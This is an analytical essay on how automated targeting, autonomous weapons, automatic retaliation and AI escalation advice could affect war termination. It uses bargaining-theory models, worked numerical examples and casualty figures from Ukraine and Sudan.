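# How automated military systems could change the way wars end

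## How wars end, and which military decisions are being automated

War termination means both the process by which fighting between armed parties stops and the branch of political science that studies it. A war can stop because one side destroys the other or forces its surrender, because the parties agree on terms, or because the fighting dies down without either. Most current research treats war as a form of bargaining, in which each side fights to get a better settlement than the other would otherwise grant and stops when it no longer expects to gain enough to justify further losses. Armed forces now leave some of the decisions in this process to software. Programs propose targets, and some weapons pick their own. Software could also fire back after an attack or advise leaders on whether to escalate. Each of these uses may change how quickly the parties learn about each other, whether they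 believe a promise to stop, and whether the shooting stops when leaders order it to.

### War as bargaining

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes a change in how war is understood that began in the mid-1990s. In the older view, states pursue victory. In the newer bargaining view, war is a bargaining failure that leaves everyone worse off than some deal they could have made in peace.

Most of this work builds on a model from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why the two sides in a war don't settle without fighting. Wars destroy lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power the war would produce.

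Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it and B has a 40% chance. Fighting would also inflict losses worth 15 on A and 10 on B, in the same units. On average, war is therefore worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any share above 45, and B should accept any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides should prefer to war, which here are those that give A between 45 and 70. A split of 60 to 40, for example, gives each side the share it could expect to win by fighting, without the losses of war.

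The range is 25 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. A change in relative power moves the range but does not change its width. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, the range would run from 65 to 90. In Fearon's notation, the prize is scaled to 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs, so the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B). The costs are measured relative to what is at stake, so where neither side has much to gain, c is large and the range is wide, even if the war would do little damage.

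To get this result, Fearon had to assume that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they wish. He also treated each state as a single person. He deliberately left out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms, although he thought such cases very important in practice.

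### Why states fight all the same

Private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, can prevent a deal. Suppose the costs of fighting equal 15% of what is in dispute for A and 10% for B. If A puts its chance of victory at 60%, it will want at least 45% of what is in dispute. If B thinks poorly of A's army and puts A's chance at 30%, it will concede no more than 40%, so no division satisfies both. With these costs, no deal is possible whenever A's estimate of its chance of victory exceeds B's estimate by more than 25 percentage points.

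Fearon argues that each state has a reason to lie about its strength, even though the two could in principle share what they know. A state that convinces its opponent it is strong gets better terms, so weak states make the same claims as strong ones, and opponents learn little from them. A state also can't reveal some strengths without losing them. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that a capability that depends on secrecy makes a poor threat, because an opponent who learns of it can prepare against it.

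Uncertainty can produce war even when nobody miscalculates. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the choice of how much to offer as a trade-off between risk and return. In the running example, B does not know whether A is strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. A strong A needs 45 to stay at peace, and a weak A needs 25. An offer of 45 guarantees peace and leaves B with 55. An offer of 25 leaves B with 75 if A is weak, but leads to a war worth 30 to B if A is strong. If B thinks the probability that A is weak is above five in nine, the low offer has the higher expected payoff, so B knowingly accepts some risk of war.

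A commitment problem can prevent a deal even if both sides know everything about each other. Both would like the deal, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and no world authority can hold that side to its word. The usual cause is an expected shift in power between the parties, but a large advantage from striking first has the same effect. Suppose surprise adds 15 points to the attacker's chance of victory. By attacking first, A could expect 75 − 15 = 60, and B could expect 55 − 10 = 45. These add up to 105, but the province is worth only 100, so no treaty can give both sides as much as they would each expect from breaking it with a surprise attack. This is true even though many treaties would be better for both than a war without surprise.

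Writers on war often give indivisible stakes, such as a throne or a holy place that the parties cannot share, as a third explanation. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted its importance, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Powell argued that even if A and B cannot divide the province, they could draw lots for it, with a 60 percent chance of A winning. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while a war fought at the same odds would be worth 45 and 30. But the loser of the draw may fight rather than hand over the province. Powell therefore counts indivisibility as a commitment problem, which leaves two basic explanations of war instead of three.

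### From the start of a war to its end

In Fearon's model, war is a single gamble that, once begun, continues until one side wins. But Wagner (2000) observed in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all real wars end because states that could still fight agree to stop. If so, the fighting is part of the negotiation, and a theory of war has to explain why the parties must fight for a while before they can agree.

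*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which two sides negotiate while they fight. They take turns making offers. Each time one side rejects an offer, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives, and the war continues until they agree or one side is beaten outright. One side knows the true odds of winning a battle, while the other can only guess. If both knew the odds, they would settle on the first offer without fighting. Battles are useful in the model because they give the guessing side information about those odds.

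Bargaining also reveals information. A battle is hard to fake, but its result is an imperfect guide to strength because a strong army can lose through bad luck. An offer or a refusal can be a bluff, yet in Slantchev's model it is more informative than a battle. Fighting loses its purpose once the two sides' expectations are close enough, even if they still disagree about who would win. In the running example, B initially believed that A had a 30% chance of winning. The true figure is 60%, but a settlement becomes possible as soon as B's estimate passes 35%, because B will then concede more than the 45 that A requires.

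The terms of the settlement also depend on the military position on the day it is agreed, which Slantchev uses to explain why armies so often rush to take ground just before an armistice. The model's one large gap, which Slantchev acknowledges, is that it assumes an accepted deal will hold.

Learning alone explains short wars better than long ones. After a few years of combat, the parties ought to know each other well, yet many wars continue. Powell cites a count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states are shorter, averaging about fifteen months from 1816 to 1985, though 13 of the 78 lasted three years or more. Better information can even make war more likely. In Powell's interpretation, Britain fought in 1939 because it had become more certain of Hitler's aims and saw that it was unwilling to satisfy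 them.

*How Wars End* (Reiter 2009) combines the two explanations. Each side learns from combat what it can demand, but a side that expects the enemy to break any agreement may refuse limited terms and hold out for total victory, as Britain did after the fall of France in 1940. Reiter tested the argument on more than twenty wartime decisions. By his count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 were "absolute", meaning that the winner annexed the loser or replaced its government.

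To explain the remaining three quarters of wars, Reiter argues that a side that distrusts its enemy may still settle if it loses hope of winning, if continuing the war would soon bring much heavier losses, if it captures ground that makes a future attack harder, or if an outside power guarantees the terms. In a review of the book, Slantchev found these explanations reasonable but incomplete, because they don't show why the parties had to fight to get a guarantor or a strip of high ground if either would solve the problem.

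Bargaining theory fits individual wars only loosely, as the Korean War shows. For the war's last fifteen months, the treatment of prisoners was the only issue blocking a ceasefire. Reiter argues that the United States feared a full exchange would return far more soldiers to the Communist side than to its own and tempt the Communists to break the peace. Slantchev, who reviewed Reiter's book alongside Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace*, knew of no evidence for that motive. *Paths to Peace* instead points to domestic politics: Truman had made voluntary return a public principle, and Stalin gained from a war that tied China to him. Predictions about automated war that start from bargaining theory are similarly imprecise, because they can show the direction of a change's effect but much less often its size.

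### Ceasefire, armistice and peace settlement

A ceasefire is an agreed or declared halt to fighting, which may or may not lead to a political settlement. The term has no universally accepted definition, according to the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), but a written ceasefire can be expected to give a start time and an area, list what the forces may and may not do, and explain how compliance will be checked. The Department separates preliminary ceasefires, which reduce violence and make room for talks, from definitive ones, which come with a wider political agreement and usually lead to disarming or disbanding forces. In 2000, Ethiopia and Eritrea first signed a preliminary ceasefire, a cessation of hostilities to freeze the conflict, and then in December a definitive one as part of the Algiers Agreement.

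*Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) reports that parties declared more than 2,000 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, and that about 70% of them had no provisions for monitoring or verification. It adds that violence rarely stops as soon as a ceasefire is declared. The arrangements can take time to put in place, the text may be vague about what it forbids, splinter groups may want the ceasefire to fail, and a party may cheat to improve its position. A ceasefire can survive some continued violence, depending on how the parties respond.

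An armistice is a formal and lasting military agreement to stop fighting, short of a peace treaty. Diplomats use the word more loosely, and the UN guidance puts it next to "truce". The best-known example is the 1953 *Agreement Concerning a Military Armistice in Korea*, signed by military commanders. It was to last "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved", but no settlement has followed. A peace settlement deals with the dispute itself, including who holds the territory, who governs it and what happens to the armies.

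Fazal (2013), in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War*, found that the share of interstate wars ending with a peace treaty has dropped dramatically since about 1950. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin report that outright victory was the most common ending from 1945 until the end of the 1970s, and that most wars since then have subsided without a treaty, a ceasefire agreement or a winner. This seems to conflict with Wagner's claim that nearly all wars end by agreement, partly because Wagner wrote about states, while civil wars outnumber interstate wars in the period the Berlin researchers cover. It is common for fighting to stop with the dispute unresolved and both sides still armed, and this situation can last for decades. Any automated systems the parties deployed during the war may stay in place the whole time.

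### Four decisions that armies can hand to machines

Lindsay breaks the bargaining model into four components (the power to win, the cost of war, each side's demands, and uncertainty about all three) and argues that AI can affect all four, in different ways and to different degrees. The net effect therefore depends largely on which decision is automated, and can't be predicted from the technology alone.

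The best-documented case is decision support, in which software finds targets or recommends actions and a person makes the decision. *AI at War*, a 2026 commentary by Lamensch, describes Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017. Maven draws on hundreds of data sources to spot patterns and suggest targets. In Ukraine, platforms from the company Palantir combine satellite images, drone video and battlefield data for the same purpose.

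A human formally approves each strike, but may give it little scrutiny. Lamensch relays an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked around 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the Gaza war. Officers often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%. These figures come from journalists, not the Israeli military, but if they are roughly right, the officers' approval was closer to a formality than a considered judgment.

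Military automation is unlikely to slow. In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By September critics at a Washington hearing were warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

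Autonomous weapons go further. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action, so the human decision is whether, where and when to switch them on. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes that such weapons already cause daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Blanchard gives no count, and one would be hard to make because states have not fully agreed on which weapons are autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds the same disagreement over the Pentagon's use of the term. For example, a drone that a pilot aims and software steers over the last few hundred metres might or might not count as autonomous.

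According to Blanchard, these weapons appeal to militaries partly because they can work without a constant radio link. This helps against jamming, but it is a problem when someone wants to call the weapon back.

Few rules specify which decisions a person must make. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles under which the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions about their use. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start work on international rules, but did not settle whether those rules will be binding. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate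 human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

Automatic retaliation is a rule under which a system returns fire or escalates without a fresh human decision. It differs from an autonomous weapon in that the enemy's act triggers it, and the human decision was made earlier, when somebody wrote the rule or turned it on. Warships have for decades carried a limited form of it, guns that in automatic mode shoot at incoming missiles without an order because there is no time for one. These guns fire at the missile, not at whoever launched it. At the other extreme, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to secure nuclear retaliation if its leaders died in a first strike,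 though most accounts say it leaves the last step to officers in a bunker. The most important case for a truce is between these two, a system that returns fire when the other side shoots across the line. There appears to be no firm public evidence that any army has delegated that decision to a machine.

AI advice on escalation influences leaders' decisions but leaves humans in control of every weapon. A program might estimate how an enemy will respond to a strike, or recommend whether to widen the war, hold back or offer terms. In the Lieber Institute's *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (2021), legal and defence scholars judged that a machine able to answer "when should we end the war?" was beyond existing technology. Language models now answer that question in seconds, but it is still unclear how good their answers are.

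Evidence of real use at this level is scarce. Lamensch reports that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but does not say for what tasks, so the case does not show that a model advised anyone on escalation. Official promises of human control are clearest for nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the government to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In conventional war, a commander or head of government still decides, but AI may change where their advice comes from. Lindsay argues that AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for. That claim still holds as a view about whose values should count, though it looks less safe as a forecast of AI's abilities than it did in 2024.

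All four kinds of delegation bear on the steps that a negotiated end to a war requires. The parties must be under pressure to settle, which comes from the losses that further fighting would bring and from what they learn by fighting. They have to signal how far they will go and when they will hold back. Because anyone can make a verbal claim, they look for costly signals, which are acts that a side without the intent would be unwilling to take. They need credible promises that neither will resume the war when it suits them, and the side under attack needs assurance that punishment will stop if it complies. Then the stop order, the command to cease fire, must reach every unit and every weapon, including those out of radio contact, and all of them must stop firing. After that, the parties have to contain incidents so that a stray shot or a local breach does not set off a chain of retaliation.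 They also need monitoring, which means observing what each side does during the halt and having some way to judge from the evidence who has kept the terms.

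## How cheaper, machine-fought war affects the pressure to settle

Losses push the parties in a war toward a settlement. If machines do more of the fighting and fewer people die, that pressure may weaken, and a war that would once have ended could continue. In a simple version of this argument, based on the bargaining model, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so it narrows as those losses fall.

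### The low-cost calculation

In the earlier example, war would cost A 15 and B 10, and the bargaining range ran from 45 to 70. Suppose both sides replace most of their soldiers with machines, and the costs fall to 5 and 4. With A's chance of winning still at 60%, war is worth 60 − 5 = 55 to A and 40 − 4 = 36 to B, so the range runs from 55 to 64. Its width has fallen from 25 to 9.

If both sides know the odds, they can still find a deal in the narrower range. If they disagree about the odds, there may be no deal both would accept. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 70%, while B thinks A's chance is 60%. At the old costs, A wants at least 70 − 15 = 55 and B will concede up to 60 + 10 = 70, so they can settle anywhere between 55 and 70. At the new costs, A wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 64, so the war goes on. A gap of more than 9 percentage points between the two estimates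 now prevents a deal, compared with 25 before.

This result depends on costs falling for both sides. Lindsay notes that AI may also destroy enemy forces more efficiently, which raises the enemy's costs and could widen the range. Suppose only A automates, and its costs fall to 5 while its machines raise B's costs to 20. With the same disagreement about the odds, A still wants at least 65, but B will now concede up to 80. A deal is possible again, but on much worse terms for B. B must also believe that A will keep fighting, which B may doubt if A is risking only machines.

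RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, using a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a side's chance of success, lowering the economic costs of war, or raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give competitors of the United States a slightly stronger incentive to use force. The dissertation advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chance of winning and makes mobilisation cheaper, because both make its commitment to the third country more credible and so deter an attack. It advises putting less weight on cutting the economic costs of fighting.

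The dissertation also looked at Russian public opinion. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the common assumption that a public will back a war more readily if robots fight it. But the scenario was about starting an intervention, and people's answers may be a poor guide to how they would feel after several years of casualties. The model also concerns the start of wars, and it applies to their end only because the odds and the expected losses also bear on whether to continue.

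### Learning through battle

A narrow range matters less if the two sides' estimates converge quickly. In the example, A and B are only one point short of a deal. If a few defeats lowered A's estimate of its chances from 70% to 68%, A would accept 63 and B would agree to that.

Slantchev argues that fighting brings the two sides' beliefs together because the side that is unsure of the odds revises its beliefs after each battle using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A wins 60% of battles or 40% of them. Each victory for A multiplies the odds that A is the stronger type by 1.5, and each defeat divides them by 1.5. If A wins seven of the first ten battles, the odds are 1.5 to the fourth power, or about five to one, and B is 84% sure that it faces the stronger type. A weak state can therefore bluff for a while,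 but its record in battle gradually reveals its weakness.

Offers speed up this learning. In Slantchev's solution, a weak opponent accepts the first offer, a moderately strong one replies with a demand the other side can accept, and a very strong one shows its strength by demanding more than the other side will accept and fighting another battle. The more the possible opponents differ in strength, the longer the war tends to last. Slantchev later published a correction to the proof of this bargaining sequence, which had miscalculated the beliefs of the side unsure of its opponent's strength, but the arithmetic of learning from battles does not depend on that proof.

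This result depends on the model's assumption that A's chance of winning a battle stays the same throughout the war. Software can change that chance between battles. Suppose A won four of the first five battles and three of the next five, but installed new guidance software in its drones after the fifth. If B can no longer learn anything about A's current strength from the early battles, it has only three wins in five to go on. The odds are then 1.5 to one, and B is 60% sure instead of 84%. If A updates its software often enough, B may never get far from its initial guess, however long the war lasts.

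Secrecy makes learning harder still. Lindsay observes that many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth and surprise, and expects clashes between automated forces to be chaotic. If small accidents decide a battle between two algorithms, the loser learns little about how the next battle will go. A captured drone may also be a poorer guide to the rest of the enemy's force than a captured tank, because its owner may have already replaced the software it runs.

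Surveillance and prediction could instead help the two sides agree on who is ahead after fewer battles, if both see roughly the same picture. AI may improve how armies collect and analyse intelligence, as Lindsay notes, and drones over the front let each side watch the other's troops, guns and supplies. A better forecast for one side alone helps less, because its opponent may still be too optimistic. Lindsay also argues that easier prediction makes human judgment more valuable and military organisations more complex, so better data may not produce a clearer view of the war. The net effect is uncertain. Surveillance probably helps each side learn faster about things a camera can see, such as the number of guns, but changing software makes it slower to learn how well those weapons will perform next month.

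Some theorists doubt that the parties learn much from each other's offers. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) observes that virtually all wars include long periods in which the sides fight without making serious offers. In Fearon's model, a rebel group that accepts a modest offer reveals that it is weak, and the government cannot bind itself not to lower the offer afterwards. Weak rebels therefore refuse, just as strong ones do, and the government has to judge the group's strength from the fighting. If the rebels hold out long enough, the government eventually prefers offering terms that even a strong group would accept to continuing the war.

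*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois, 2011) reaches a similar result by dropping the assumption that the parties take turns making offers. When both sides can make an offer at any moment, they hold to extreme demands for much of the war, each hoping that the other will give in, even as their uncertainty falls. If real wars are closer to these two models than to Slantchev's, the cost of holding out matters more, and cheap machines would do more to prolong a war.

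### Wars of attrition between machines

No two armies have ever fought a war without human combatants, so predictions about such a war rest on theory and analogy. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that if machines lower the cost of fighting, wars will become more frequent and less decisive. Suppose one army of remotely operated weapons destroys another. The defeated government has lost equipment it bought to avoid losing soldiers. It can refuse the winner's terms, look for allies and build more and perhaps better machines. Gartzke therefore expects such a victory to be short-lived unless the winner harms the loser in some other way, gains a military lead or stops the loser from rearming.

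When machines are easy to replace, the two sides also learn less from battles about who will win. A side that loses 1,000 drones a month and builds 1,000 is no weaker. Its opponent has to estimate how long its factories, suppliers and money will last, and may learn little about them at the front. Gartzke expects the winner to be tempted to attack or seize the loser's industry, since the loser's military power now comes from it.

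Gartzke also gives an argument on the other side. The value of a machine is easier to predict than the value a society places on its people. If both sides can predict what they would lose in a war between machines, they should be able to reach a deal without fighting. A war that happens anyway is probably about something harder to estimate, such as how much each side cares about the stakes or how many lives it would give up for them, and destroying machines reveals little about either. Gartzke concludes that a contest between machines could settle a minor dispute, in which the loser would rather make a modest concession than escalate, but would be much less likely to settle a major one.

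A side that cannot win by destroying machines may look for people to attack. Gartzke's example is Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. A weaker opponent facing an army of machines cannot reach any soldiers, so it may attack the civilians of the stronger country or its allies. Stronger countries may also turn to attacking civilians. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War intending to bomb military targets precisely, but killed very large numbers of civilians. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which fits this argument. If Gartzke is right, the low losses in the calculation above would not last, because each side would look for ways to inflict more.

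Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models a war of attrition in which each side knows exactly how strong the other is but is unsure of its motive. There is a small chance that the opponent is fighting for revenge or out of ethnic hatred and will never compromise, so an ordinary opponent has reason to pretend that it won't either. Each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. Agreement comes later if the two sides spend less time fighting, or if the difference between the losses they inflict on each other gets smaller. In the running example, that difference falls from 5 to 1 when machines take over the fighting. So in this model, too, a war with lower losses should take longer to settle, even though neither side is mistaken about the odds.

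Ramos-Mercado tested the model on wars since the 1820s. Days of negotiation that coincided with a pause in major battles were associated with more fighting afterwards. Combatants may pause more often in wars that were going to be long anyway, so Ramos-Mercado used changes in countries' populations and industrial capacity to isolate the effect of the pauses. This made the estimated effects larger by orders of magnitude, which is a reason to be cautious about their size. The evidence is also indirect, since a pause in fighting is only loosely comparable to a war that machines have made cheaper.

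Mediators often say that parties negotiate seriously only in a "mutually hurting stalemate", when neither can win and both find continuing unbearable. Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace negotiations in the Middle East and North Africa for more than ten years, argues in *Sabotage from Afar* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones can produce a stalemate that neither side finds unbearable. They reduce the number of soldiers each side needs and loses, and let the weaker side keep fighting. They also encourage leaders to believe that the next technical upgrade will bring victory. The advantage from an upgrade is usually temporary, because the enemy responds with jamming, thermal blankets or drones of its own, but each round can prolong the war.

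The hope of an upgrade gives a side more reason to delay settling when fighting does it less harm. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that next month's upgrade will win it another 20 points' worth of the province. The expected gain from waiting a month is 5% of 20, or 1 point. If a month of fighting does B 2 points' worth of harm, it should settle now. If machines have cut that harm to half a point, B should wait, and it will have the same reason to wait the month after.

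Drones can also end a stalemate. Al-Ali's own examples include Azerbaijan, which won its war against Armenia with Turkish help, and Ethiopia, where the government bought combat drones in late 2021 as Tigrayan forces advanced toward the capital. Whether drones prolong a war seems to depend on how soon the other side can get them or learn to stop them.

### The ethics of ending a clean war

Leaders may also have a weaker moral reason to stop a war if they lose machines rather than people. Tragbar's *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination* starts from the philosopher Darrell Moellendorf's work on jus ex bello, the ethics of when to end a war. Moellendorf holds that a party must end a war when the moral costs it expects from continuing are out of proportion to its aims. Tragbar argues that even if autonomous weapons deliver the "clean" war their supporters promise, with precise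 attacks that spare civilians, moral costs might no longer determine when the war ends. The war would become a technological contest of attrition that lasts as long as the parties can obtain and afford the weapons. Perhaps only rich states could fight this way, so the decision to stop would depend more on economics than on ethics.

This may be less troubling than it sounds if the war kills nobody, since the main moral reason to end a war is that it kills people. Tragbar's argument is more worrying when only one side has few casualties. That side's leaders might count their own losses and overlook the enemy's soldiers and civilians, although Moellendorf's principle, as Tragbar describes it, does not exclude them. Gartzke predicts that the violence will move toward civilians, which makes a one-sided war of this kind more likely than a war in which only machines are lost.

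### Casualties in Ukraine and Sudan

The argument so far has assumed that war between machines kills few people, but recent wars with heavy drone use have killed many. The news outlets Meduza and Mediazona estimate that at least 490,000 Russian service members with registered deaths had been killed by the end of September 2026, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). They based the estimate on a database of deaths that hackers obtained from Russia's state statistics agency, which the outlets checked against other records and judged genuine. The total in the title includes missing soldiers and depends more heavily on statistical methods. Ukraine's General Staff, a party to the war, reports 432,519 Russian casualties in 2026, already above its previous record from 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s 2026 Troop Losses Match Four Regions’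 Population*.

These totals show that a war can still kill many soldiers after armies add huge numbers of drones. Lindsay drew the same lesson from Ukraine in 2024, writing that drones on both sides can make a contest of endurance worse. The totals do not show how many of the soldiers were killed by drones, or how many would have died without them. They also do not show what would happen if machines replaced the infantry, because Russia still sends large numbers of men to attack.

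The losses also do not seem to have produced much pressure to settle. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia had its highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026 and lost 2,980 troops on 8 November, around the time of peace talks in Abu Dhabi. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps attributed this partly to rigid orders to take places by a set date, so that Moscow could point to gains during the negotiations. Slantchev's model would lead us to expect this rush for ground before an armistice, though the account comes from Russia's enemy.

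One explanation is that settlement depends on the harm war does to whoever makes the decision, and leaders do not bear their soldiers' losses. If Russia's leaders give little weight to these deaths compared with what they hope to gain, the bargaining range could be narrow even in a war that has killed hundreds of thousands. A commitment problem could also keep the war going, and we can't tell from casualty figures which explanation is right. In either case, saving soldiers' lives with machines might change a leader's calculation less than the simple example suggests, because the leader may have given those lives little weight already.

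Civilian casualties in Ukraine were 63% higher from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. h.ua's *Жовтень 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of UN figures, gives 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured, up from 2,127 and 10,254. In October 2026, 372 civilians died, about twice as many as in October 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 of them, guided bombs killed 92 and short-range drones killed 68. The UN figures combine long-range drones with missiles, so the full share of deaths from drones is unknown.

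The link to drones is clearer in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. *Sudan: UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (allAfrica, 2026), a UN press release, reports that the UN Human Rights Office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026 and attributed more than 1,630 of them, nearly three-quarters, to drones. According to the release, the real toll is probably higher. In the first half of the year, the office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. From 20 October to 4 November, it attributed 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities in 11 states to the Rapid Support Forces.

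This looks much more like Gartzke's prediction than like a clean war. But the UN also found that the parties had targeted civilians throughout the conflict, so drones may have extended the reach of an existing practice more than created a new one. Gartzke's explanation is that attackers turn to civilians because there are no soldiers left to attack. That does not fit Sudan well, since both sides still have plenty of soldiers.

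The argument that machine-fought war reduces the pressure to settle applies better to the foreign governments involved in the war. Al-Ali writes that the United Arab Emirates supports the Rapid Support Forces with drones operated by private contractors, and that an undeclared Turkish drone force helps the army from an airbase in Egypt. Such governments risk few of their own people and can deny involvement, so they have little reason to seek a quick settlement. This may not last. In a policy brief for the Egmont Institute, Goxho (2026) argues that drones have spread so widely that states can no longer assume remote warfare will protect them from its consequences.

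Wars were already getting longer before cheap drones and AI targeting, though cheap drones may be making the trend worse. Vision of Humanity, reporting on the 2025 Global Peace Index, says the share of conflicts that ended in a decisive victory fell from 49% in the 1970s to 9% in the 2010s, and that peace agreements also declined.

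## Signals of resolve and restraint when machines do the fighting

A government that wants to end a war on acceptable terms has to convince its enemy that it will keep fighting if the terms are bad and stop if they are good. An announcement alone proves little, so the government has to signal its intentions through actions that require sacrifice. Machines reduce the sacrifice that many military actions require, which may make those actions less convincing.

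### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared two ways to make a threat believable. A state sinks costs when it pays up front for a step such as moving an army to a border, and the money is spent whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it does something, such as publicly promising to defend an ally, that will hurt it only if a challenger attacks and it backs down. Almost all later research on costly signals between states builds on this distinction, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

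*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference between a resolved and an unresolved defender. Its figures are multiplied here by 100. A defender holds territory that a challenger may attack. In a war, the defender would have a 60% chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 150 from fighting. A resolved defender values the territory at 300. It expects 0.6 × 300 − 150 = 30 from a war, so it would rather fight than give the territory up. An unresolved defender values the territory at 80. It expects 0.6 × 80 − 150 = −102 from a war, so it would give in. The challenger does not know which kind of defender it faces. If it were sure the defender would fight, there would be a 40% chance that it would stay away.

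An unresolved defender that passed as resolved would have a 40% chance of keeping territory worth 80, a gain of 32 on average. To rule out this bluff by sinking costs, a resolved defender has to sink 32. It can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty of about 53 for backing down. An unresolved defender that copied this would have a 60% chance of incurring the penalty, so it would gain nothing on average. The resolved defender never incurs the penalty, because it never backs down.

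This is why leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands. But tying hands also makes war more likely. With a penalty above 102, even an unresolved defender would rather fight than back down. It would accept such a penalty for a two-thirds chance of deterring the challenger, though not for a 40% chance. It would then have to fight the remaining third of challengers over territory it would otherwise have conceded.

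Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. Mobilising an army costs money immediately, but it also improves the state's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible once the model includes both effects.

### Acts that show a wish for peace

A side that offers peace has to show that it would not exploit an enemy that lowered its guard. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones would.

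Suppose two sides, A and B, are fighting over a province. A stops attacking for a week, and B uses the time to dig in, so A loses 8 points' worth of the province. If A wants a settlement, the pause is worth 12 points to it because it makes one more likely. If A only wants B to relax before the next offensive, the pause is worth 5. Only a sincere A would pause, so B can believe the signal. If A lost only 3 points by pausing, it would pause whether or not it was sincere, and B would learn nothing. If it lost 15, it wouldn't pause in either case.

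Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, they reported strong support for the direction of the predicted effects, though participants did not risk being overrun if they trusted the wrong opponent.

Cheap automated weapons can make restraint more informative, even though they make attacks less so. Suppose A could destroy one of B's power stations but spares it as a gesture. A gives up the value of destroying the station, minus the losses and expense of attacking. If the attack would have put pilots at risk, A may have had good reasons to hold back anyway. If A could have used a few cheap drones, it gives up more by sparing the station, so the gesture should be more convincing. The gesture only works if B knows that A could have hit the station and had the weapons to spare.

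A unilateral pause in drone attacks is an ambiguous sign of restraint. Drones don't tire, so exhaustion doesn't explain the pause as it might for a human army. But the side may have stopped to rebuild its stocks or update the drones' software, and it can resume within minutes. Announcing the pause publicly commits the side to some extent, because breaking it early would be embarrassing.

A withdrawal reassures an opponent only if it is hard to reverse. Soldiers who leave a town might have to fight to retake it, but long-range drones that move back 50 kilometres may still be able to strike it. To reassure its opponent, a state would need to withdraw whatever takes longest to bring back, which may be its soldiers, its air defences or the stations that control the drones.

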